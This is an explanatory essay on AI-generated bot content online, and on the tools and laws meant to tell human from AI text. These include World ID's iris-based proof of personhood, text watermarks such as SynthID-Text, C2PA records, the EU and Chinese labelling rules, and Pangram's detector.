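OpenAI can answer that rivals would have supplied the same thing. In its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it described itself as "only one part of the world of AI". The Independent noted that Meta launched Vibes, its own feed of AI videos, shortly before Sora. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its developer can't ban them. According to OpenAI, the Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" favours Chinese models of this kind, though both groups in the June 2026 report used ChatGPT.

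Suppose OpenAI's models write 50 of every 100 AI posts on a platform, and people would otherwise have used rival models for 40 of those 50. OpenAI has then supplied half of the posts but increased the total by only 10. On these invented figures, blocking spammers from ChatGPT would achieve fairly little.

That calculation leaves out OpenAI's effect on its rivals. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed other companies to release chatbots sooner and spend far more on them, so some of the 50 posts from other models may also be due to OpenAI. This effect was probably largest in the early years, when few models were as good or as easy to use. By late 2026 there are many substitutes, and a spammer banned from ChatGPT can switch within minutes. These substitutes limit what OpenAI could achieve alone, but they do little to excuse it for what people do with its own models.

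Another reply is that most people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes, which is almost certainly true. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, reported in September 2025 that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, mostly for practical advice, information and help with writing. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or comment on text the user had supplied.

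But with so many messages, rare misuse can produce a lot of content. If one message in 10,000 produced a comment for a fake account, ChatGPT would write 1.8 million of them a week. It could be very useful to its users and still supply enough fake comments for Altman to notice.

### Does Altman gain from the worry?

The other charge against Altman concerns World, formerly Worldcoin. World sells proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a real and unique person, ideally without revealing who. If bots are everywhere, more websites will want such a check. The Daily Dot reported that one X user made the accusation by quoting Altman's post with "Worldcoin founder says" in front of it.

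Altman has a conflict of interest, because one of his companies makes it cheaper to imitate people online and another sells a way to prove that you're human. But there is no evidence that he wrote the post to promote World, which he didn't mention. The post also exposed OpenAI to blame from thousands of people, a reaction that someone planning an advertisement for World would probably have anticipated.

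Altman's interest in World makes his word weaker evidence, because he might have said the same thing even if it weren't true, and he gave no other evidence. It doesn't weaken evidence that others collected, such as the description of fox8 that researchers gave two years before his post. His interest is more relevant to what should be done about bots, because he would gain if websites chose World's solution over a competitor's or over none at all.

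### "Some bad things happening"

In an interview that Politico published on 4 October 2026, Altman said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and "people having the agency". He was answering a question about how he differed from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and wasn't discussing bots or the dead internet theory. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) changed "some bad things happening" to "some harm" in its headline.

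In a longer extract in Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that a single laboratory should keep it and hand out the benefits, calling this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He wouldn't accept it even if it meant no major hacks, no misuse and "zero scams", because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He excluded "the really catastrophic risks", such as a serious loss of control to AI, from this argument. He had also backed Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic replied that the rules it proposes would apply only to those models.

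A year before the remark, Altman had said on a podcast that he expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology" (Çıtak, 2025, *Sam Altman*), so the remark wasn't a sudden change of mind.

Fake accounts seem to be among the harms Altman would tolerate, since he named scams and misuse. Most people accept a similar tradeoff with email, which is worth having even though it carries a lot of fraud. But he described a choice between one laboratory controlling AI and the public putting up with misuse, and that leaves out most of what OpenAI could do about bots. It could watermark ChatGPT's text or publish estimates of how much of it appears on X, without stopping anyone from using ChatGPT. His comparison of good and bad also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A marketing firm may save hours by using AI, while the members of a forum have to work out which visitors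 are real people.

Two days after the interview appeared, Aronoff (2026) argued in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of how to regulate their companies. Much of the reaction to Altman's post fits that description. People argued about whether he was a hypocrite, but hardly anyone asked OpenAI how many of the accounts used its models.

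## What could keep human and AI content apart?

No method available in December 2026 reliably separates human content from AI content across the internet, but three approaches partly help. Proof of personhood can limit how many accounts one person runs, although a verified person can still post AI text. A watermark can show that a particular company's model helped produce a text, unless someone has rewritten it. Platforms can also run AI detectors on submissions, but detectors work worst on short replies like the ones Altman sees on X.

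### How World ID works

The best-known proof of personhood is World ID, from the identity project that Altman co-founded. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists three ways to get one: taking a selfie, submitting a government ID, or visiting an "orb", an iris-scanning device about the size of a football. Each company that accepts World ID decides which of the three it requires, so "verified human" can mean different things on different sites.

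The orb is the most elaborate of the three. It works like this:

1. The person installs World's app, which creates two linked keys on their phone, one private and one public, as the trade site Biometric Update describes.
2. The orb photographs their eyes and uses infrared and ordinary sensors to check that a live person is present, according to a summary by the identity company Dock.
3. The orb turns the image into an iris code, a string of bits that describes the pattern of the iris.
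4. A server compares the code with those of everyone who enrolled earlier. If none matches, the person's public key counts as belonging to a new, unique human.
5. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that its owner holds one of the verified keys, without revealing which one.

The last step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Worldcoin's *Zero-knowledge proofs* gives the example of proving that you are over 18 without giving your date of birth.

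A website also needs to stop one person from opening 50 accounts. The phone therefore sends a code with the proof:

code = hash(private key, website and action).

A hash turns any input into a number, or code, that nobody can practically work backwards from. The same person always gets the same code for the same action on the same site, so the site can refuse a second registration. The person gets a different code on another site. World's white paper, available in a copy hosted by World DAO, explains how developers use these codes.

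This could change how platforms deal with spammers. Meta removes hundreds of millions of fake accounts because the people behind them can open more. If a site bans a code instead, the person using it can't come back under another name. But someone the site bans by mistake can't come back either.

Step 4 gets harder as World grows. World DAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service* acknowledges that comparing each new code with all the earlier ones takes more and more computing. Mistakes also grow faster than membership. Suppose two different people's codes match by accident once in a trillion comparisons. By the time 20 million people had enrolled, the server would have made about 200 trillion comparisons and wrongly refused about 200 people. By the time a billion had enrolled, it would have wrongly refused about 500,000, or 2,500 times as many errors for 50 times as many members.

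### World's progress so far

World wants to verify a billion people. By November 2025 it had scanned less than 2 per cent of that number, or fewer than 20 million people, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). If about six billion people use the internet, that is at most one in 300 users. A social network that required an orb scan would turn away almost everyone. If the scan were optional, the lack of one would be very weak evidence that an account was run by AI.

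Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, laid off an undisclosed number of its more than 500 employees in June 2026. TechSpot reports that the company had struggled to show how the orb could make money. In July, the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its cryptocurrency to investors, who can't resell it for 12 months (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). By then World ID had links with Tinder, Zoom, Docusign and the log-in company Okta.

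In October the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck also adopted it, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). Bain Capital is hardly an independent customer, because its cryptocurrency arm has invested in Tools for Humanity and bought tokens in the July sale. The firms will keep orbs in their offices to enrol employees. Enrolling employees is much easier than enrolling the public, because an employer can tell its staff to have the scan, while X would have to persuade hundreds of millions of strangers.

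On Zoom, people who pass the check appear with a small blue badge, which signals that they are human and are who they claim to be. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Axios that World ID was meant to work more like a replacement for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, than like a traditional identity system. The Zoom badge is closer to an identity system, so it is more useful against someone impersonating a colleague, but it isn't the anonymous proof of being human that a forum would want.

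### Who holds the iris codes?

People can change a stolen password but not their irises. Nusca's newsletter describes World as having no central database of individuals, yet World has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled to check that the person is new. To avoid keeping the iris codes in one place, World splits each code into pieces and gives them to different organisations.

For example, the number 7 can be hidden by splitting it between two organisations. One holds a random number, such as 112, and the other holds −105. The two numbers add up to 7, but neither organisation can learn anything about the 7 from its own number alone. With a technique called multi-party computation, the organisations can work out whether two codes match without putting either code back together. The protection fails if enough of the organisations secretly cooperate, so people still have to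 trust them not to.

The campaign group Privacy Guides (2025) objects to how much World wants to run. World's app combines the ID with payments, chat, games and cryptocurrency, which the group finds hard to reconcile with the company's praise of decentralisation. The white paper partly supports this criticism, because under it Tools for Humanity itself runs the uniqueness check, though it says this shouldn't be permanent.

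Regulators have objected to how World gets people's consent and questioned whether it can delete their data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data. That December, the Bavarian regulator that supervises World in the EU told it to give people a proper way to delete their iris codes. Brazil's regulator stopped it from paying people for scans in January 2025, on the grounds that payment could undermine free consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete data it had collected there.

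World appealed against the Bavarian order, arguing that it had already deleted its old iris codes and that the pieces it now uses are anonymous. Whether they are anonymous depends as much on law as on technology. The legal question is whether information still counts as personal if no single organisation can read it but the system can recognise an eye it has scanned before. Sada told Fortune that people don't have to give "Sam or any of us your photo" and that anyone can inspect the code.

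In the white paper on World DAO's site, World also claims that its cryptography makes it impossible to link a person's use of World ID in different apps. That may be true of the proofs themselves, but websites can still match people by email address, internet connection or writing style.

### A verified person can still post AI text

World ID shows that a real person enrolled, but not who writes the account's posts a year later. A verified user can paste in text from ChatGPT or let a program run the account all day. An AI agent such as one of OpenAI's Dots would post under its owner's badge if it used the owner's accounts. Most of the LinkedIn slop that Ohanian complained about would also pass this check.

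People can also sell or lend their credentials. Repeating the face check makes that harder, but the owner could complete the check and hand the phone back.

Proof of personhood is much better at stopping one operator from posing as a crowd than at keeping out AI writing. The fox8 network had 1,140 Twitter accounts. If Twitter had required a unique person for each one, the operator would have needed 1,140 people willing to lend their identities. At an assumed $30 each, that would cost about $34,000, which is too much for most spammers but affordable for a government.

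### Phone numbers, IDs and blue ticks

Most platforms use cheaper checks. The most common is a phone number, which is a weak check because one person can have thousands. In October 2025, Europol announced that police had shut down a service in Latvia that rented out numbers from about 40,000 active SIM cards. Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found in 2025 that passing a text-message check for a fake American account cost about 26 cents. At that price, verifying every account in the fox8 botnet would have cost around $300.

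A government ID is much harder to get in bulk, since the state has already checked that each one belongs to a different person. But sending a copy to a website reveals the person's name, and the website or its contractors may leak it. In October 2025, Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' IDs from a company that handled its customer service. Hundreds of millions of people also have no official ID, which is one of World's better arguments for scanning eyes.

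After the University of Zurich's experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in May 2025 that the site would need to know whether its users were human and, in some places, whether they were adults. He said Reddit didn't want to know their names and would use outside companies to check. In June 2026, TechSpot was still describing World as a possible partner.

X requires subscribers to confirm a phone number before they get a blue tick. Neither that nor the subscription fee kept out the inane replies from blue-tick accounts that users began to notice in 2023. The subscription may even have helped the bots, because X shares revenue with subscribers and shows their replies more prominently.

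### How a text watermark works

A watermark marks the text itself, whichever account posts it. A language model writes by choosing each word from a list of candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and a random number normally determines which one the model picks. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they fit the pattern.

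Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In its simplest form, the model draws two candidates for each word. A key gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss, and the model picks one with a 1 if it can. In human text, about half the words score 1. In watermarked text, wherever the two candidates are different words, the chosen word scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do.

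Suppose the candidates differ for 40 per cent of the words. Then

share of words scoring 1 = 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.6.

A watermarked passage of 200 words would have about 120 ones, and a human passage about 100. A human passage would have 117 or more by chance about 1 per cent of the time. A detector that used 117 as its cutoff would catch about 70 per cent of watermarked passages. At the same false positive rate, it would catch about 95 per cent of 400-word passages but only about 16 per cent of 50-word passages, and 50 words is long for a reply on X.

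OpenAI got similar results with its own watermark, textGrain. In its tests on psychology texts, the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages, with a target false positive rate of 1 per cent (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The detector did much worse on mathematical texts because they leave a model less choice of words. After "2 + 2 =", for example, a watermark can't change the next word without making the answer wrong.

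Editing makes AI text harder to detect. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17 per cent when someone had changed a quarter of the words. The method described above has the same weakness. If the key uses the three preceding words, a word keeps its correct score only when it and those three are all unchanged. Changing a quarter of the words at random leaves about 32 per cent (0.75⁴) with the correct score, which destroys about two-thirds of the pattern. A spammer can get another model to make these changes.

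### What a watermark proves

A watermark shows that a company's model probably chose many of the words, but not whose ideas they were. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press officers who used Claude just to tidy up, translate or format their own drafts could end up with watermarked documents. The risk is small for light corrections, because Claude chooses too few words to leave a clear pattern, but it is real for translations, where Claude chooses all of them. Someone who carefully writes a post in Polish and has Claude translate it into English would get the same mark as someone who asked for 500 words on any subject.

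The absence of a watermark proves even less. The text may be too short, or someone may have edited it. It may come from a model with no watermark, or from one whose watermark the detector can't read because each company has its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says some of the company's older models may also fail to leave a reliable mark when a user changes certain settings.

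Ordinary readers can't check for text watermarks. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, while OpenAI offers its own only to researchers and expert groups it approves. OpenAI is worried about missed watermarks and false positives, and in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) it describes the technology as having "significant limitations". The caution is sensible, because at a false positive rate of 1 per cent a public tool would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human texts. But restricted access means the watermarks won't help someone reading replies on X unless X gets access to the detectors and uses them.

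The watermark is also less useful against bots because of where OpenAI applies it. In October 2026 the company announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU, two years after news that it had been holding back such a system. The watermark is not the default elsewhere. Customers who use OpenAI's models directly in their own software can turn it on in any country, but it is off by default. Someone running hundreds of accounts on X would probably use the models this way and has good reason to leave the watermark off. Anthropic, by contrast, marks text from its supported models worldwide, partly because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region.

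A spammer can avoid both companies by running an open-weight model. Google has published its text watermark for others to use, as InfoQ (2026) reports, but nobody can make an anonymous operator switch it on.

### Signed records for pictures and video

Pictures and videos can carry a signed record of where they came from, and the main standard for this is C2PA. The software that makes an image attaches a record identifying itself as the source and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since.

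The record can also support a claim that a picture is real, because some camera makers use C2PA. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Adobe and the BBC have also adopted it. Even a valid record from a camera doesn't prove that the picture shows a real scene, since someone could photograph an AI image on a screen.

The note is separate from the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and saving the file in another format may remove it. OpenAI therefore also hides a watermark in the pixels, which it says may survive some of these changes but carries less information. The note and the watermark work well together when platforms look for them, as LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube did in the March 2026 test.

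Instagram has done less well. In September 2026, users reported that it was applying its AI label to photos in which people had only removed the background, but not to obvious AI images, according to a summary on the gen-ai.news page for *We’re ‘dangerously close’ to dead internet theory, says Pangram’s CEO* (2026).

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark what their systems generate, including text. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Most of the labelling duties had applied since August, although BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, published on 2 December, gave the impression that they all began that day.

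| Law | Start date | Covers AI text? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems | Yes | AI providers and organisations that publish AI content |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes | AI providers, platforms and users |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after a delay from January | No | Large AI providers, then large platforms from January 2027 |

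About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply. The Australian magazine Information Age reports that they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and that very short text is exempt. The exemption makes technical sense, but it probably covers most replies on X.

The rules for people who publish AI content have large gaps too. They must label deepfakes and AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest. But the text needs no label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, or if an editor has taken responsibility for it. Private individuals are exempt unless they regularly earn money from what they post. An account that earns a regular income from X's payments might therefore count as a business and have to label a deepfake, while someone who posts the same deepfake for fun would not.

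AI systems that hold conversations with people must also make clear that they are AI. This seems to cover a bot that argues with strangers on X, whose operator could be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 50. But a regulator has to find the operator first. California has had a similar problem since 2019, when it banned bots that hide what they are to sell something or influence a vote.

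China's rules go further by involving the platforms. AI companies must add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden labels, and if they find none but detect signs of AI, they must tell users that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. This covers content whose creator removed the label, but a platform that guesses wrong can put an official-looking warning on a person's own work.

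California's newer law covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would do nothing about the accounts Altman described.

Suppose AI made 300 of the 1,000 posts in a feed, and 200 of those 300 are labelled. Of the 800 posts without a label, 100 are still AI-made, or one in eight. On average, the feed is more trustworthy than it was without labels. But the unlabelled AI posts will tend to come from people who deliberately avoided the label, and readers may now trust those posts more.

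### Platforms that use detectors

A platform can look for AI text without anyone's cooperation by running a detector such as Pangram. The question-and-answer site Quora, which bans AI content, runs most submissions through Pangram, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Substack took a milder approach in summer 2026, letting readers scan a newsletter with Pangram and judge the result themselves (CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026)).

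False positives do more harm under Quora's approach, because a mistaken flag can get a person's answer removed. Pangram claims to flag only one human text in 10,000. At that rate, a site receiving a million human posts a day would wrongly flag about 100. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it would wrongly flag 10,000. Substack's approach, which one critic summed up as "guilty until proven human", does not remove any content, but it exposes writers to accusations from readers.

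Spammers can also use a public detector to practise evading it. Pangram's founder has acknowledged that users already change their prompts until the detector returns a score of 0 per cent. If it missed 2 per cent of AI texts and each attempt were independent, a spammer would need about 50 attempts to get one through. At the two-thirds of a cent per article that the publishers' lawyers calculated, those attempts would cost about 33 cents, plus the cost of the checks. Pangram can respond by limiting free scans and retraining its model on texts that got through, so neither side has a permanent advantage.

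### Pangram's warning

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has said that the internet is "dangerously close" to the dead internet theory. He told Thompson (2026), in *AI Slop Is Breaking the Internet. Can We Save It?*, that the danger is an "echo chamber of bots talking to bots" where nobody can find anything worthwhile. He expects bots to make up 99 per cent of traffic soon.

Spero has a financial interest in people being alarmed about the internet. His company, Pangram, charges platforms and individuals for its detector, and Menlo Ventures led a $9 million investment in it in July 2026. Some of his figures are also somewhat high. He said that bots had passed half of internet traffic, which is true of Cloudflare's count of requests for HTML but not of its count of all requests. He also said that 40 per cent of the internet was AI-generated in May 2025, citing the research with the Internet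 Archive. That paper estimated about 35 per cent of new English pages, including pages that AI had only assisted with.

But Spero also corrected a claim that would have helped him. Thompson quoted a New York Times report that AI had helped create nearly half of X posts over 50 words. Spero replied that Pangram's study had found AI text in 29 per cent of posts of at least 250 words and about 9 per cent of those with 50 to 250 words. On LinkedIn, the figure for long posts was 41 per cent.

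These are the most relevant numbers yet for Altman's remark about X, and false positives alone couldn't explain them if Pangram's false positive rate is anywhere near what it claims. But they don't show how many accounts are run by language models. A person can paste one AI-written essay into an otherwise human account, and a bot that posts only short replies wouldn't appear in the study. The share is also much lower among shorter posts, but it may not keep falling below 50 words, because bots can produce short replies in bulk.

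### Do labels and filters work?

Most of the evidence on labels is about trust, and it isn't encouraging. In experiments by Altay and Gilardi, people trusted headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true. A label can tell readers how a text was produced, but many will take it as a judgement on whether the text is true.

The best evidence that filters work is indirect. Graphite found that AI articles are much rarer in Google's top results than among new articles. Google bans unhelpful mass-produced pages whether a person or an AI wrote them, so it may be keeping out AI articles without identifying them. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which probably helps explain why they get so few streams, although most new tracks by unknown musicians get few listeners anyway.

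Smaller sites may find it harder. Digg, a link-sharing site that Ohanian had helped to buy and relaunch, shut down in March 2026 and blamed AI agents, though a struggling start-up has an obvious reason to blame bots instead of a lack of interest. According to Ministry of Testing's *Dead Internet Theory and the rise of Intranets?* (2026), the agents had filled sites with derivative content and then voted for it, and Digg depended on votes to decide what people saw. A detector wouldn't have solved this problem, because a vote contains no text to examine. Digg needed to know that each vote came from a different person, which proof of personhood is meant to establish.
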